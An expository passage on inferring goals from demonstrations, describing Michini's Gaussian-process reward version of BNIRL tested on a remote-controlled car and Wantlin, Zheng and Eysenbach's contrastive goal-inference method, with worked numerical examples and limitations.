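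### Gaussian-process rewards for driving

Even BNIRL's simple subgoals need a new definition in a continuous space, because an agent has almost no chance of reaching one exact point. Michini solved this in 2013 by replacing the point with a smooth bump of reward around it.

The bump comes from a Gaussian process, a prior over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. A kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Michini gives the process one known value, a positive reward at the subgoal, and the process spreads that reward to the surrounding states. With the kernel used in the experiments, the reward falls to 61% of its peak one length scale from the subgoal and to 14% two length scales away.

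The rest of the method resembles BNIRL. The candidate subgoals are visited states, but Michini skips any state too close to an existing candidate. A second set of Gaussian processes approximates the value of each action for each subgoal, using the demonstrated states as reference points, which avoids dividing the space into a grid. The Chinese restaurant process then groups the actions.

Continuous actions also complicate the softmax likelihood, because the sum over actions becomes an integral. Michini divides by the best action's value instead:

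score(a) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / (largest value of exp(β Q(s, b)) over actions b)

The program estimates the denominator by trying several evenly spaced actions. The best action always scores 1, but the scores do not add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. A subgoal under which all actions are equally good gives every action a score of 1, so it can score higher than a subgoal that predicts the recorded actions well but not perfectly.

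Michini tested the method on a remote-controlled car. The quadrotor flights described earlier used the simpler controller-based likelihood, not Gaussian-process rewards. The car's state consisted of its forward and sideways velocity, turning rate and wheel speed. A person drove it for 30 seconds, including ordinary turns and turns in which the car drifted sideways. With β = 25 and α = 0.001, the program found six subgoals within about 200 rounds. Michini identified them as standing still, driving straight, turning left, turning right, drifting left and drifting right. The car then performed three of these manoeuvres by itself, closely matching the demonstrated paths.

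Ten further recordings of the same kinds of manoeuvre did not noticeably increase the number of subgoals. However, the driver had been told to repeat a few distinct manoeuvres, so the test does not show what would happen if the turns varied smoothly from gentle to sharp. The minimum distance between candidates may also have limited the number of subgoals, although Michini found that the results were not very sensitive to α.

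The recording with three turning radii, where the number of subgoals depended on β, comes closer to this problem. Michini points out that the same recording could have come from someone who was trying to repeat a single turn and kept missing. In that case, the driver's skill could be measured by the value of β at which the program starts to find more than one subgoal, which was about 10. To tell whether the driver pursued three goals carefully or one carelessly, the researcher needs to know more than the recording shows, either what the driver intended or how precisely the driver can steer.

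A 2015 journal article by Michini and three co-authors combines this method with BNIRL and reports experiments on the quadrotor and the car.

### Inferring a goal as a point

A more recent method uses no clusters. In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026, first released in October 2025) treat a goal as a single point in a continuous space of states and train a neural network to estimate that point from one demonstration.

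The training uses no human demonstrations or rewards. A simulated agent picks a state it has rarely visited, tries to reach it, and records the attempt. From many such attempts, a contrastive network learns to distinguish the states that followed an action from states in other attempts, which lets the agent estimate how likely each action is to lead to a given goal. A second network learns to predict from these attempts which goal the agent was pursuing. The agent chose the goals itself, so the correct goal for each attempt is known.

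Given a demonstration, the second network turns each step into a normal distribution over possible goals, and the program multiplies these distributions together. Suppose one step's distribution is centred 4 metres away with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and another's is centred 6 metres away with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Their product peaks at 5.6 metres and has a standard deviation of 0.9 metres. The agent then heads for the most probable goal. It does not have to solve a new decision problem or sample from a posterior, because it did the slow computation in advance.

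Wantlin and colleagues prove that their training objective leads to the right distribution over goals if the agent's policy is optimal and the demonstrator behaves the same way. The proof matters because some faster methods infer people's goals from where they spend their time, which can be misleading. In one of their examples, an agent starts in state 1 and wants to reach state 2. Each attempt to move succeeds half the time, and the agent stays in state 2 once it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.5, state 1 gets two thirds of the discounted time. Judging by time alone, the agent would seem to want to stay in state 1, although it tried to leave at every step it spent there.

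In tests with simulated robots, the method imitated demonstrations better than two earlier methods that also train without rewards. One of them did worse even when it could learn from expert data. Combining evidence from separate steps also worked better than giving the network a whole trajectory at once.

A more demanding test used an ant-like robot that ran forward, jumped or flipped, tasks that don't consist of reaching a place. The researchers added the speed and rotation of the robot's body to the goal space, so a flip could correspond to a state of fast rotation. The method again did better than the two earlier ones. But the researchers had to choose which quantities to add, just as Choi and Kim had to supply features. Wantlin and colleagues also acknowledge that not every reward function amounts to reaching a state.

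The method also has a prior over goals, but it is implicit rather than specified as G0. The network learns from the goals the agent practised, so the exploration rule determines which goals have high probability under this prior. If the agent never reached some part of the space, the network has little basis for recognising that a demonstrator is heading there.

Estimating a separate point for each demonstration suits goals that never repeat, but it wastes information when goals do repeat. Suppose ten demonstrations share the same goal and each locates it with a standard error of 0.5 metres. A model that groups them in one cluster can reduce the error to about 0.16 metres. Wantlin and colleagues' method would return ten slightly different goals, each with the original error.
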